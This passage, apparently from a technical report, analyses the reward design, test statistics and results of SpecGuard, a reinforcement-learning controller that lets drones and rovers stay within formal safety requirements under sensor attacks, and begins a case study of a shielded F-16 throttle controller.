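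Every formula has one comparison inside one temporal operator, so the reward is easy to compute. The score at each step needs only the current measurement, whereas Aksaray and colleagues' method requires the learner to keep a window of past states. Dash and colleagues say that SpecGuard can work with any requirements written in STL, but the template is narrower than that. It cannot express the earlier battery rule, under which a low battery triggers a return home within a minute, because that rule has a second comparison and a response time.

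Read literally, the twelve formulas also contradict one another. The altitude must always be above 10 metres, which a drone on the ground violates before it takes off. The horizontal speed must always exceed 5 metres per second, which rules out a vertical landing. The geofence allows a vertical distance of at most 10 metres. If PX4 measures this from the same point as the altitude, the drone cannot be both inside the fence and above the minimum altitude.

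Some of these conflicts probably arise because the formulas apply a limit meant for one phase of flight to the whole mission. Judging by their names, `NAV_MIN_LTR_ALT` sets a minimum altitude for loitering and `MIS_TAKEOFF_ALT` sets an altitude for take-off. A monitor that identifies the current phase of flight, like Volocopter's, would let an engineer apply each limit only in its own phase.

### What the policy observes and commands

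The policy takes twelve numbers as input: the vehicle's position, velocity and acceleration along three axes, and its roll, pitch and yaw angles. The requirements also depend on the distance to obstacles, the location of the next waypoint and the time left to reach it, but the input includes none of these. The policy could learn where the obstacles are in a familiar environment from its position, but it would need more information in a new one. It may receive some additional information, since the network's input layer has a size of 24.

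At each step, the policy chooses one of six commands, each a small movement forwards or backwards along the vehicle's x, y or z axis. It has no command for holding still or moving diagonally, so it can only approximate these by alternating between commands.

Software then converts the command into a form the autopilot can use. It looks up the smallest movement the vehicle can make along the chosen axis and uses the vehicle's heading to convert that movement into velocities relative to north. It then calculates accelerations and angles from these velocities and sends everything to PX4 or ArduPilot as override commands. The autopilot calculates the thrust.

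Dash and colleagues describe the policy as replacing both position and attitude control. But the autopilot still has to produce the motion, so SpecGuard is closer to the policies that output velocities or waypoints than to Eschmann and colleagues' policy, which sets motor speeds. That level of control suits these requirements, since most of them concern where the vehicle goes and how fast.

The printed rule for choosing a command also uses the reward. It multiplies the policy's probability for each command by that command's reward, then picks the command with the highest product. Suppose the policy gives "+x" a probability of 0.5 and "+z" a probability of 0.3, and their rewards are 4 and 7. The products are 2.0 and 2.1, so the drone moves along +z, even though the policy gives +x a higher probability. Under this rule, a mistake in the reward can affect a flight directly as well as through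 training.

### From a measurement to a score

Dash and colleagues reject the simplest reward, a binary one, because it gives the learner too little feedback. It would be 1 for each requirement that holds and 0 for each that does not, so a drone 6 metres from an obstacle would get the same reward as one 60 metres away, even though the difference matters for choosing the next command. *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover*, a tutorial by Dash and Pattabiraman (2025) on securing such vehicles, adds that a policy trained on sparse rewards will not generalise.

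SpecGuard instead uses what Dash and colleagues call a compliance-based reward, inspired by STL robustness, which grades how well the vehicle meets each requirement. They give four reasons for scoring each requirement with a sigmoid. A sigmoid keeps the score within a fixed range, which they say helps balance trying new actions against using known good ones. Engineers can also fit one to any condition, it changes smoothly between satisfaction and violation, and it helps the learner balance several requirements at once.

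For an obstacle at distance $d$, the printed score for avoiding collisions is

$$\rho_{\text{collision}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2}{1+e^{-k(d-5)}} - 1 & \text{if } d < 5 \\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } d > 5 \end{cases}$$

and for a deviation $b$, the score for staying within the boundary is

$$\rho_{\text{boundary}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1+e^{k(b-10)}} & \text{if } b < 10 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } b > 10 \end{cases}$$

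The constant $k$ sets how steep the curve is, and each requirement has its own $k$. Setting $k = 1$ shows how the formulas behave. Dash and colleagues give no numerical examples, so the results below are this report's own analysis of the formulas as they appear in the preprint.

At 4 metres from an obstacle, the collision score is −0.46. It approaches 0 as the distance approaches 5 metres, then jumps to 1. The boundary score is almost 1 on the planned route, 0.73 at a deviation of 9 metres and just over 0.5 at the limit. Beyond the limit it drops to 0.

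Both scores therefore jump at the threshold between satisfaction and violation. Changing $k$ cannot remove the jumps, because the exponent is zero at the threshold for every $k$. The jumps need not harm training, since PPO, the algorithm Dash and colleagues use, does not need a smooth reward. A jump can even help by making compliance clearly more valuable than a narrow miss.

The flat parts of the curves matter more. The boundary score is 0 everywhere outside the boundary, so a drone that has strayed 11 metres scores the same as one that has strayed 40, and its score does not improve as it starts to return. The collision score is flat on the safe side of its limit. It rewards a drone at 3 metres for backing away, but it is the same at 5.1 metres as at 50, so it does not fall as a drone nears the limit. A learner has to discover from experience that flying towards a wall leads to low scores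 later. The motivating complaint about binary rewards, that they hide how near the drone is to an obstacle, therefore also applies to the collision score while the drone complies.

Sigmoids put metres and metres per second on the same scale, from 0 to 1, except for the collision score, which can fall to almost −1. But $k$ determines how much each metre changes the score. For a landing speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, a correctly oriented sigmoid with $k = 1$ would give 0.5 at the limit and only 0.62 at a standstill, so landing more gently would hardly change the score. With $k = 10$, the score at a standstill would be 0.99. These constants, like Beirami and Islam's reference values, are in effect part of the specification, although it doesn't state them.

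### Adding the scores

Dash and colleagues add the scores, whereas STL takes the smallest margin. They argue that maximising the total lets the policy make fine adjustments to balance all the requirements at once. Dash's doctoral thesis, *Software solutions for mitigating physical attacks against robotic autonomous vehicles*, accordingly describes SpecGuard as multi-objective policy learning.

Adding the margins avoids shadowing, in which the worst margin hides any improvement in the others. Shadowing is severe when requirements contradict each other. If the formulas applied literally from take-off, the altitude margin would start at −10 metres, and nothing the drone did later could raise the overall minimum above that. The sum still rewards the learner for meeting as many requirements as possible for as long as possible.

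The disadvantage is that a good score on one requirement can make up for violating another. For example, two drones are scored on five of the requirements, again with $k = 1$. Drone A meets all five, three of them narrowly. Drone B flies at a comfortable altitude and speed but is 15 metres off its route, well outside the boundary.

| Requirement | Drone A | Score | Drone B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
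| Deviation below 10 m | 9.9 m | 0.525 | 15 m | 0 |
| Altitude above 10 m | 10.1 m | 0.525 | 15 m | 0.993 |
| Altitude below 20 m | 10.1 m | 1.000 | 15 m | 0.993 |
| Speed above 5 m/s | 5.1 m/s | 0.525 | 8.5 m/s | 0.971 |
| Speed below 12 m/s | 5.1 m/s | 0.999 | 8.5 m/s | 0.971 |
| **Total** | | **3.574** | | **3.928** |

Drone B gets the higher reward, although it violates a requirement that Dash and colleagues class as critical. STL's minimum, applied to the plain margins, would give drone A +0.1 and drone B −5. A larger $k$ reduces the problem, because scores rise quickly to 1 once a requirement holds, but it also brings the reward closer to the binary version.

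The two altitude scores together are highest at 15 metres, halfway between the limits. The two speed scores together are highest at 8.5 metres per second, although the written requirements allow any speed between 5 and 12. A drone flying a one-kilometre route takes about 118 seconds at 8.5 metres per second and 84 seconds at 11.9, and both speeds comply. The middle of the range leaves more room for error in a gust or under attack, but an operator in a hurry might prefer the faster flight.

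#### Obstacles count twice

"Avoid collisions" and "keep a distance from obstacles" have the same threshold, PX4 setting and STL formula. STL scores combined requirements by their smallest margin, so repeating one changes nothing, but a sum counts it twice. The second obstacle score has a slightly different curve, $1/(1+e^{-k(d-5)})$ below 5 metres and 1 above.

| Obstacle distance | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 4.9 m | More than 5 m |
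|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | −0.91 | −0.76 | −0.46 | −0.05 | 1 |
| Keep a distance | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Together | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.19 | 0.43 | 2 |

Coming within 5 metres therefore lowers the drone's reward by at least 1.5 per step. Between about 4.3 and 5 metres, the drone receives less reward than if it kept its distance, but the combined score is still positive.

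The repetition helps the policy favour the more critical requirement when two conflict, which Dash and colleagues say their reward does. They give the example of a drone that accepts a lower boundary score to avoid a collision. The numbers support this example. Moving from 5 to 9 metres off the route lowers the reward by 0.26, and even leaving the boundary lowers it by no more than 1, while coming too close to the obstacle lowers it by more than either.

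Without the repetition, the priority would be much weaker. Barely crossing the 5-metre limit would bring a penalty of just over 1, and reaching a waypoint can add up to 0.99, so the two would nearly cancel out. Even with the repetition, a drone that returns inside the boundary and reaches a waypoint in the same move can gain up to 1.99, enough to outweigh a small violation of the obstacle limit.

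The boundary and the geofence, which are also on the critical list, get no extra weight. Violating the boundary carries a penalty of at most 1 per step, the same as exceeding the speed limit. To prioritize the boundary and geofence, an engineer would do better to set explicit weights than to enter a requirement twice, because anyone who reviews the reward can see a weight.

#### Adding over time

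The learner also adds the rewards from successive steps, so high scores at some steps can make up for a low score at another. When the drone flies at 14, 12, 11, 9.5 and 12 metres, its minimum-altitude scores are 0.98, 0.88, 0.73, 0 and 0.88, which total 3.47. A steady flight at 11 metres totals 3.66, so SpecGuard's reward ranks these two flights correctly, unlike the sum of the plain margins. The sigmoid limits how much the drone can gain by flying very high. But a steady flight at 10.5 metres totals only 3.11, less than the first flight, which violates the requirement.

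Because most of the scores are positive, the learner also benefits from staying in the air. This removes the incentive to crash early that Eschmann and colleagues had to correct, but it may create an incentive to delay finishing the mission. A drone that cruises at 15 metres and 8.5 metres per second, on its route and clear of obstacles, receives a reward of about 6.9 per step from the seven requirements on obstacles, boundary, altitude and speed. If a training flight ends when the drone reaches its last waypoint, the learner would collect more reward by delaying. This incentive disappears if all training flights have the same length.

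A policy trained on the sum can still meet its requirements. In Dash and colleagues' tests without attacks, policies trained on the graded reward had no violations, while those trained on the binary reward had a violation rate of about 25 per cent. When a drone can meet every requirement comfortably, doing so also earns the most reward, so the sum and the minimum largely favour the same behaviour. They differ when requirements conflict or leave little room, which is also when an engineer most needs to know what the policy will do. The reward alone cannot provide a guarantee for those cases, and Dash and Pattabiraman list formal guarantees as future work.

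### The waypoint score

The waypoint requirement is the only one of the twelve that uses "eventually". The drone has to come within 5 metres of the waypoint at least once between times $t_i$ and $t_j$. For a distance $w$ from the waypoint, the printed score is

$$\rho_{\text{waypoint}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1+e^{k(w-5)}} & \text{if } w < 5 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } w > 5 \end{cases}$$

This is the boundary formula with 5 in place of 10. The score for something the drone must do once therefore has the same form as the score for something it must always do, and it includes neither "eventually" nor the time interval.

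Suppose a drone must reach a waypoint within 60 seconds, with one sample per second. One drone arrives in time, passes at distances of 4, 2 and 4 metres, and flies on. It satisfies the requirement and earns 0.73 + 0.95 + 0.73 = 2.41. Another arrives after 90 seconds and hovers 2 metres from the waypoint for ten seconds. It misses the deadline but earns 9.5. Discounting makes later rewards worth less, but it doesn't treat arriving after 61 seconds very differently from arriving after 59.

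The autopilot may limit the gain from hovering by switching to the next waypoint once the drone is close enough. The measured distance then jumps, and the drone has to fly on to earn more reward. But if the autopilot switches at, say, 2 metres, the learner can still collect reward by circling at 3 metres. At the last waypoint, the autopilot has nothing to switch to, so the drone can stay there until the training flight ends.

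The waypoint score also gives the learner no credit for approaching, since it is 0 at both 5.1 metres and 500 metres. Dash and colleagues criticise binary rewards for the same sparse feedback. The boundary and minimum speed requirements help a little by keeping the drone near its route and moving, which makes it more likely to come across the waypoint. However, a drone that flies back and forth along the first stretch of the route also satisfies both requirements.

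Dash and colleagues call the grading of their scores "reward shaping", but the scores are not differences in a potential, so Ng and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Adding differences in a potential based on the distance to the next waypoint would give the existing reward the missing guidance without changing which policy is best. To reward meeting the deadline, the designer would also have to give the learner a clock and a record of whether the drone has already visited the waypoint, since the twelve inputs include neither.

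### Three scores that run the wrong way

The preprint's appendix lists a score for each of the twelve requirements. As printed there, the scores for landing speed, take-off speed and loiter radius reward the opposite of what the requirements demand. Examples with $k = 1$ show the reversal:

| Requirement | Complies | Score | Violates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing speed at most 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0 | 3 m/s | 0.92 |
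| Take-off speed at least 2 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 0 | 0.5 m/s | 0.82 |
| Within 8 m of the loiter point | 6 m | 0 | 12 m | 0.98 |

A learner trained on these scores would get more reward for landing hard, taking off slowly and drifting away from its loiter point. Changing $k$ cannot fix the scores, because even a negative $k$ gives 0 when the drone complies and a positive score when it does not.

The order of the formulas suggests a copying error. From minimum speed to loiter radius, they alternate between rewarding values above the threshold and rewarding values below it. This is right for the minimum and maximum speeds, which come first. The next two requirements are a maximum for landing and then a minimum for take-off, so the alternation gives both the wrong formula. Swapping the two formulas would correct both. The loiter radius, which comes next, also has the wrong formula and should have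 the same form as the maximum speed.

The geofence score appears to have a milder fault. The requirement is to stay more than 1 metre inside the fence, but the printed rover formula gives 0.5 just past 1 metre, 0.27 at 2 metres and almost 0 at 10. The rover would therefore score highest by driving along the edge of the permitted area. Here, making $k$ negative or adding a missing minus sign to the exponent would fix the fault, because the formula already gives 0 for a violation.

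Other parts of the preprint suggest that its printed mathematics differs from the software that flew. The equations that convert movement from the vehicle's own axes to north-aligned ones contain a minus sign where a rotation needs a plus. At a heading of 45 degrees, they would turn forward and sideways commands into motion along the same line, so the vehicle could not have followed its routes. An algorithm in the appendix also applies a sigmoid when a requirement is satisfied, whereas the printed collision score is constant in that case.

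The test results also support this. A policy that had learned to land at several times the permitted speed would probably not have completed 500 missions without a violation. Most likely, Dash and colleagues trained on correct scores and made mistakes when they wrote them up. They have released their code, so an engineer who wants to reuse the reward can check each score there against its requirement.

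If such an error got into the training code, it would be hard to notice in the summed reward. Nine of the twelve scores would still reward the right behaviour, and the total would rise during training and level off as usual. Dash and colleagues treat that levelling off as a sign that the policy has become optimal, but the policy can be optimal only for the reward as coded. Schirmer's fuel monitor, which calculated the fuel used instead of the fuel remaining, had the same kind of fault and had passed its writers' tests. For SpecGuard, it would be enough to calculate each score at one compliant and one non-compliant value before training and confirm that the compliant value scores higher.

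## SpecGuard in simulation and on real vehicles

Dash and colleagues tested SpecGuard on more than 18,000 simulated missions, each lasting one to five minutes, and on 40 missions with a real drone and a real rover. The simulations used a PX4 quadcopter and an ArduPilot rover in ten detailed 3D settings, such as suburban streets, high-rise districts, a factory hall and a beach. Most of the missions involved false sensor readings. One experiment compared SpecGuard's graded reward with a binary one without falsifying any readings.

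### Graded and binary rewards

The team trained both versions of SpecGuard, the main controller and the backup, with each reward. They then flew the quadcopter on 500 missions for each of the four combinations, using false alarms to activate the backup. Both versions had a violation rate of about 25 per cent when trained with the binary reward and violated no requirements when trained with the graded reward.

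Zero violations in 500 missions is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, so chance during the flights cannot explain the difference. But Dash and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs, so luck in training could explain part of it.

The vehicle, requirements and learning algorithm were the same for both rewards, so this is the most direct evidence that SpecGuard's reward matters. But the rewards differ in scale as well as in grading. The binary reward subtracts 2 points per step when the drone comes too close to an obstacle, because two of the twelve requirements have the same obstacle formula. With $k = 1$, the graded reward subtracts between 1.5 and almost 3, depending on the distance, so it penalises a near-collision more heavily relative to the other requirements. A binary reward with larger obstacle penalties might have closed some of the gap.

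A likely reason for the rest is that the graded reward encourages the drone to keep a safety margin. Under the binary reward, a drone at 10.1 metres gets the same reward as one at 15 metres, and a gust can push it below the 10-metre limit. The graded altitude scores are highest in the middle of the permitted range. This explanation does not apply to obstacles, since neither reward changes once the drone is more than 5 metres away. A breakdown of the 25 per cent by requirement would help to test the explanation, but the paper gives only the total.

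### Training with false sensor readings

A policy that complies when its sensors are accurate may fail if they give false readings, so SpecGuard has a second training phase in which another learner, the Attack Agent, chooses which sensor to corrupt, by how much and for how long. Dash and colleagues preferred this to random errors, which would rarely include slow drifts or coincide with difficult moments such as the change from take-off to cruising.

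Training alternates between SpecGuard, which learns to reduce disruption to the mission, and the Attack Agent, which learns to increase it. Each one's policy stays fixed while the other learns. Training ends when both learners' average rewards stop changing much. Dash and colleagues take this to mean that both policies are optimal, but two learners can also settle without either finding its best strategy.

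Such training takes a lot of computation because the learner would have to encounter errors of every size, in every sensor and in every phase of flight. A GPS error can reach 50 metres along each axis. State reconstruction reduces this range. While the sensors are reliable, the software records the vehicle's recent states. When the detector raises an alarm and a diagnosis program identifies the corrupted sensor, the software uses a model of the vehicle's motion to estimate the affected values from the recorded states, and leaves the other sensors' readings unchanged. The policy then has to handle only the remaining estimation error.

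The team compared this method with two alternatives on ten simulated missions with GPS and gyroscope errors:

| Method | Mean squared error, position | Mean squared error, attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion, as in PX4 | 18.91 | 8.67 |
| Filtering with a neural network | 10.33 | 4.62 |
| State reconstruction | 3.25 | 1.28 |

If the position figures are in square metres, the typical error with state reconstruction is about 1.8 metres, compared with 4.3 for sensor fusion.

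Dash and colleagues write the reward as a function of the policy's inputs, which are estimates during an attack. If the training software calculated the reward from these estimates, a drone could receive the full reward for an estimated position inside the boundary while its true position was outside. A designer can avoid this in simulation, where the true position is available. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) computes the reward from the true state while the policy acts on the corrupted one. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) measures the difference between a drone's perceived and true clearance from obstacles in its tests.

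### Violations and recoveries

The specification violation rate is the percentage of intended violations that actually occur. Each attack is meant to cause a violation, so a rate of 100 per cent means that every attack succeeded. On unprotected vehicles, all of them did. (The definition does not fit the attack-free missions, where nobody intended a violation. The 25 per cent there is probably the share of missions with at least one.)

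The recovery success rate is the percentage of attacked missions that the vehicle completes, ending within 5 metres of its final waypoint. A crash or a stall counts as a failure. A vehicle that breaks its speed limit or strays outside its boundary can still count as recovered.

The tests cannot have applied the twelve formulas exactly as printed, because Dash and colleagues report violations of "keep a distance from obstacles" but none of "avoid collisions", which has the same formula. They presumably counted a collision violation only when the vehicle hit something. Their statement that SpecGuard never violated a critical requirement therefore means, for obstacles, that it had no collisions, though it sometimes came closer than 5 metres.

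### Results under attack

The team tested SpecGuard against overt attacks, which add a large sensor error at once, and stealthy attacks, which add small errors that accumulate and are harder to detect. Each version of SpecGuard flew 2,400 missions, 400 for each of six sensor types.

| SpecGuard version | Violation rate, overt (%) | Violation rate, stealthy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
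| Main controller | 14.8 | 18.7 | about 20 |
| Backup controller | 13.5 | 14.8 | about 5 |

The backup trained faster because it did not have to learn normal flight. It also brought vehicles back into compliance about three times as fast after an alarm. If the missions were split evenly between the two kinds of attack, chance could explain the difference between the versions under overt attacks, but probably not under stealthy ones. Dash and colleagues used only the backup for the remaining experiments. However, the backup does nothing until the detector raises an alarm, and they did not measure how often the detector misses an attack.

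The backup recovered the vehicle in 92.1 per cent of missions under overt attacks and 90.4 per cent under stealthy ones. Under overt attacks, the vehicle violated a requirement in 13.5 per cent of missions, so at least 5.6 per cent of missions counted as recovered despite a violation. Missing the final waypoint by more than 5 metres violates the waypoint requirement. If the team counted these misses as violations, they account for 7.9 of the 13.5 percentage points.

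The results for individual sensors look better than they are. Dash and colleagues report a violation rate of at most 3.33 per cent for each of the six types of sensor, but rates that low cannot average 13.5 per cent. The figures make sense if each is a share of all the missions, including those that targeted other sensors. The rate among missions that targeted a given sensor would then be up to 20 per cent, six times the reported figure. Barometer errors caused no violations, because state reconstruction could work out the altitude from the GPS and the optical flow sensor, which tracks motion. For the other sensors, recovery lengthened missions by 3 to 7 per cent, or at most about 20 seconds in a five-minute flight.

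### Comparison with five earlier methods

Dash and colleagues ran 1,200 missions per method for each kind of attack. Under overt attacks, the five earlier methods had violation rates of roughly 66 to 79 per cent and recovered the vehicle in 37.5 to 46 per cent of missions. The table gives the results under stealthy attacks.

| Method | Approach | Violation rate (%) | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
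| SSR | Replaces sensor readings with a model's predictions | 81 | 35 |
| UnRocker | Filters errors out of sensor readings | 86 | 17 |
| FTC | Learned policy corrects the commands | 90 | 17 |
| PID-Piper | Second controller takes over | 70 | 39.8 |
| DeLorean | Reconstructs the state, keeps the normal controller | 69.5 | 43 |
| SpecGuard | Reconstructs the state, learned policy takes over | 14.8 | 90.4 |

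The comparison of violation rates favours SpecGuard because only SpecGuard was trained on the requirements. In one example, the drone had to stay above 25 metres. When gyroscope errors sent it into a dive, FTC prevented a crash but then continued the flight at 15 metres. FTC worked as intended, since it is designed to keep the aircraft flying.

The recovery rates are a fairer comparison, since every method should prevent crashes. Collisions accounted for 81 per cent of failures with DeLorean and UnRocker, more than 90 per cent with the other three earlier methods, and none with SpecGuard.

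### Removing one component at a time

Two further experiments, with 1,200 simulated missions each, show how much SpecGuard's components contribute. In one, the team kept state reconstruction but used the vehicle's normal controller. The violation rate rose to 60.4 per cent and the recovery rate fell to 45.8 per cent. In one flight, a GPS error led the controller to overcorrect until the drone crashed. This setup closely resembles DeLorean and performs similarly under overt attacks.

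In the other experiment, Dash and colleagues trained the policy against the Attack Agent without state reconstruction. The violation rate was 67.9 per cent, and SpecGuard recovered about half as many vehicles as before. They conclude that adversarial training alone did not prepare the policy for the variety of attacks in the test.

Both components are clearly necessary, but neither experiment varies the reward, and the only comparison of rewards took place without attacks. It is therefore unclear how much of the 92.1 per cent recovery rate comes from the STL-based reward, and how much any competent policy would achieve with the same state reconstruction. Training a third policy under attack with a conventional hand-written reward would have shown this.

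### Unfamiliar settings and two false sensors

To test SpecGuard in new settings, the team trained it in suburbs and flew it among high-rise buildings, then did the reverse. In the high-rise setting, the violation rate was 14.6 per cent under overt attacks and 16.7 per cent under stealthy ones. In the suburbs, the rates were 12.1 and 14.8 per cent. These rates are close to those in the settings used for training.

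Each policy's violations reflect what its training lacked. The suburban policy avoided hitting buildings but sometimes flew within 5 metres of them when turning at street corners. The high-rise policy, which had encountered few trees in training, broke its altitude limits while climbing or descending to get around trees.

This performance suggests that SpecGuard does receive obstacle distances, either through inputs the paper does not list or through the reward in the printed rule for choosing commands.

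When GPS and gyroscope errors occurred together, the violation rate rose to 24 per cent across 600 missions. Dash and colleagues had excluded such cases from the attacks SpecGuard is meant to handle, because it is difficult to interfere with two sensors on a moving vehicle at once.

### Forty missions on real vehicles

For the tests on real vehicles, the team installed SpecGuard in the autopilot of a Tarot 650 drone and an Aion R1 ground rover. The trained network ran on each vehicle's microcontroller. Each vehicle completed 20 missions of one to three minutes, half with overt attacks and half with stealthy ones.

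| Vehicle | Violation rate (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Mission delay (%) | Extra processor time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarot drone | 10 | 90 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Aion rover | 5 | 100 | 5.9 | 13.7 |

In one mission, the rover drove straight with an obstacle along its right side. Without SpecGuard, false gyroscope readings made it veer right and hit the obstacle within five seconds. With SpecGuard, it held its heading throughout the attack.

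Neither vehicle crashed, and the percentages agree with the simulations. But 18 recoveries in 20 missions is compatible with a true rate from about 68 to 99 per cent. The missions tested SpecGuard with real motors, real weather and a small processor. However, the team added the sensor errors in software, as earlier studies had done, so the missions did not test it against the messier errors that physical interference might produce.

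SpecGuard needs about twice as much extra processor time as DeLorean, which could matter on a small drone that also has to process camera images. It adds less than 2 per cent to the size of the autopilot software.

During the drone's example flight, SpecGuard held the altitude near 10 metres. Dash and colleagues report no violations, although the printed requirement is to stay above 10 metres. They must have either set a lower limit for this flight or allowed some tolerance.

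### Stopping 7 metres from the target

In about 8 per cent of simulated missions under overt attack, SpecGuard kept the vehicle safe but did not bring it close enough to its target. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a drone receiving a false GPS signal flew from its third waypoint towards the fourth, which had two obstacles nearby. It kept its distance from them and landed 7 metres from the target. In another, a rover whose target lay among four obstacles stopped 8.2 metres away.

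The reward can make stopping short the better choice. As an illustration, take the three scores that concern obstacles and waypoints, again with $k = 1$:

| Position | Avoid collisions | Keep a distance | Reach waypoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m from obstacle, 6 m from target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 m from obstacle, 1 m from target | −0.46 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

A drone that has to choose between these two positions gets a higher reward by staying away from the target. Both positions have an overall STL robustness of −1, because in each case one requirement has a margin of −1 metre. The preference for missing the target over approaching the obstacle therefore comes entirely from the reward, and most operators would probably agree with it here.

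Some missions may have a position that satisfies both requirements. At 5.5 metres from the nearest obstacle and 4.5 metres from the target, the total would be 2.62, the highest of the three. But the learner may never find this position because the waypoint score does not rise as the vehicle approaches. Errors in the reconstructed position could also contribute to a miss.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Dash and colleagues propose training the policy to imitate examples of better paths. That would help if a compliant position exists and the policy has failed to find it. If none exists, the examples would train the policy to fly closer to obstacles than the specification allows, and the operator should instead move the target or change one of the limits.

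The 5-metre limit also affects how serious these failures appear. The drone's landing has a robustness of −2 metres and the rover's −3.2, so the drone would have succeeded with a limit of 7.5 metres. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots against formal specifications, gives an example in which one attempt passes by 0.056 millimetres and a very similar one fails by 14.9 millimetres. Publishing the robustness of every mission would show how many failures were near misses.

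### Replication and later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the SpecGuard experiments. The publication list of the lab at the University of British Columbia shows that SpecGuard has a badge for making its code available, while the lab's tool for simulating sensor attacks has one for code that reviewers also found reproducible. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) compares its recovery method with two other techniques, but not with SpecGuard.

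A later paper from the same lab, *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), instead trains a drone controller with a hand-written reward for approaching the target, minus penalties for tilt and abrupt movement. It also drops the Attack Agent, because adversarial training is slow and protects mainly against the kinds of errors that occurred in training. In the agent's place, one neural network receives the exact details of each sensor error in simulation and summarises the drone's condition for the policy. A second network then learns to produce the same summary from the last 200 sensor readings alone.

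ARMOR recovered a simulated quadcopter without a crash in 88 per cent of missions, compared with 83 per cent for a conventional adversarially trained policy. The difference was larger for errors not seen in training. After training only on GPS errors, ARMOR succeeded in 60 per cent of missions with gyroscope errors, and the adversarially trained policy in none. SpecGuard has not been tested this way, but its state reconstruction might help it do better than the adversarially trained policy.

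ARMOR's 88 per cent and SpecGuard's 92.1 per cent are not directly comparable, because the simulators and missions differ. Dash and colleagues did not test the two controllers against each other. ARMOR's reward contains no terms for obstacles, altitude limits or a geofence, and its tests do not measure violations of such requirements. Its success shows that a drone can recover from false sensor readings without an STL-based reward, but does not show that the drone would also comply with the twelve requirements.

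## An F-16 throttle controller with the requirement enforced in flight

SpecGuard applies its requirements mainly during training. Beirami and Islam instead train a throttle controller with a tracking reward, then use a shield to check its commands against an STL formula during flight. A shield changes a policy's command when a requirement is at risk. In their case study, a simulated F-16 must reach and hold a commanded airspeed.

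### The requirement and the reward

The policy sets the throttle ten times a second for 60 seconds. With $V$ for the airspeed and $V^*$ for the target, normally 500 feet per second, the requirement is

$$G_{[50,60]}\left(\frac{|V - V^*|}{V^*} \le 0.05\right).$$

The airspeed must therefore stay between 475 and 525 feet per second for the last ten seconds. The formula does not constrain the first 50 seconds, so an aircraft that stalled at second 20 would still comply if it recovered in time.

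Beirami and Islam trained the policy with PPO. At each step it receives the reward

$$r_t = -|e_t| - \alpha\,(\Delta u_t)^2 + \beta\,[\,|e_t| \le 0.05\,],$$

where $e_t$ is the airspeed error as a fraction of the target and $\Delta u_t$ is the change in throttle. The last bracket is 1 when the error is within 5 per cent and 0 otherwise. They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by a coarse search and do not give the values.

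The reward leaves out only the time interval of the STL formula, although they write that they did not build STL into the reward. The bonus tests the same 5 per cent band as the formula. The robustness of that band is $0.05 - |e_t|$, so the first term of the reward is the robustness shifted by a constant. The reward therefore combines a graded score and a binary score for the same predicate.

Without the time interval, the reward can favour a flight that violates the formula. Suppose one aircraft flies at exactly the target speed for 50 seconds and then 6 per cent too slow for the last ten, while another flies 4 per cent too slow throughout. Only the second flight complies. If we ignore discounting and throttle changes, the first earns $-6 + 500\beta$ and the second $-24 + 600\beta$, so the violating flight earns more whenever $\beta$ is below 0.18. As with SpecGuard's reward, the conflict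 matters little when the aircraft can comply easily.

### Split conformal prediction

The shield has to predict how the airspeed will respond to a throttle setting, and it has to allow for errors in that prediction. It uses a simple linear model,

$$\hat V_{t+1} = a V_t + b P_t + c u_t + d,$$

where $P_t$ is the engine power, $u_t$ is the throttle, and $a$ to $d$ are constants fitted to recorded flights. Split conformal prediction then turns the model's past errors into an error bound. "Split" means that the engineer fits the model on one part of the data and measures its errors on the rest, called the calibration set.

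Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, give the rule for choosing the bound. For $k$ calibration errors and an acceptable miss rate $\delta$, the bound is the $p$-th smallest error, with

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

Suppose the nine calibration errors, in feet per second, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0. Beirami and Islam use $\delta = 0.30$, which gives $p = 7$, so the bound is the seventh-smallest error, 0.7. If the next error is drawn independently from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has at least a 70 per cent chance of being no larger than the seventh.

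The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, and it works for any predictor, since a poor one gets a wide bound. A lower miss rate needs more data. With $\delta = 0.05$ and nine errors, $p$ would be 10, so there would be no finite bound. That miss rate requires a calibration set of at least 19 errors.

The 70 per cent is an average, and the errors that exceed the bound may cluster at the worst moments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, tested a similar shield in simulated cars that keep their distance from the car in front. More than 97 per cent of the errors that exceeded the bound occurred while the car in front was speeding up or braking.

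### Choosing the throttle

At each step, the shield evaluates the throttle settings within a fixed distance of the previous one. For each setting, it predicts the airspeed up to six steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, extends the prediction by the error bound in both directions, and computes the lowest robustness for any airspeed in that range.

Suppose the aircraft is flying near the lower edge of its band and the error bound is 2 feet per second. The throttle is at 0.40 and can move to any setting between 0.35 and 0.45. The policy outputs 0.37.

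| Throttle | Predicted airspeed (ft/s) | Lowest airspeed within the bound (ft/s) | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 475.5 | 473.5 | −0.0030 |
| 0.37 | 476.3 | 474.3 | −0.0014 |
| 0.40 | 477.5 | 475.5 | 0.0010 |
| 0.45 | 479.5 | 477.5 | 0.0050 |

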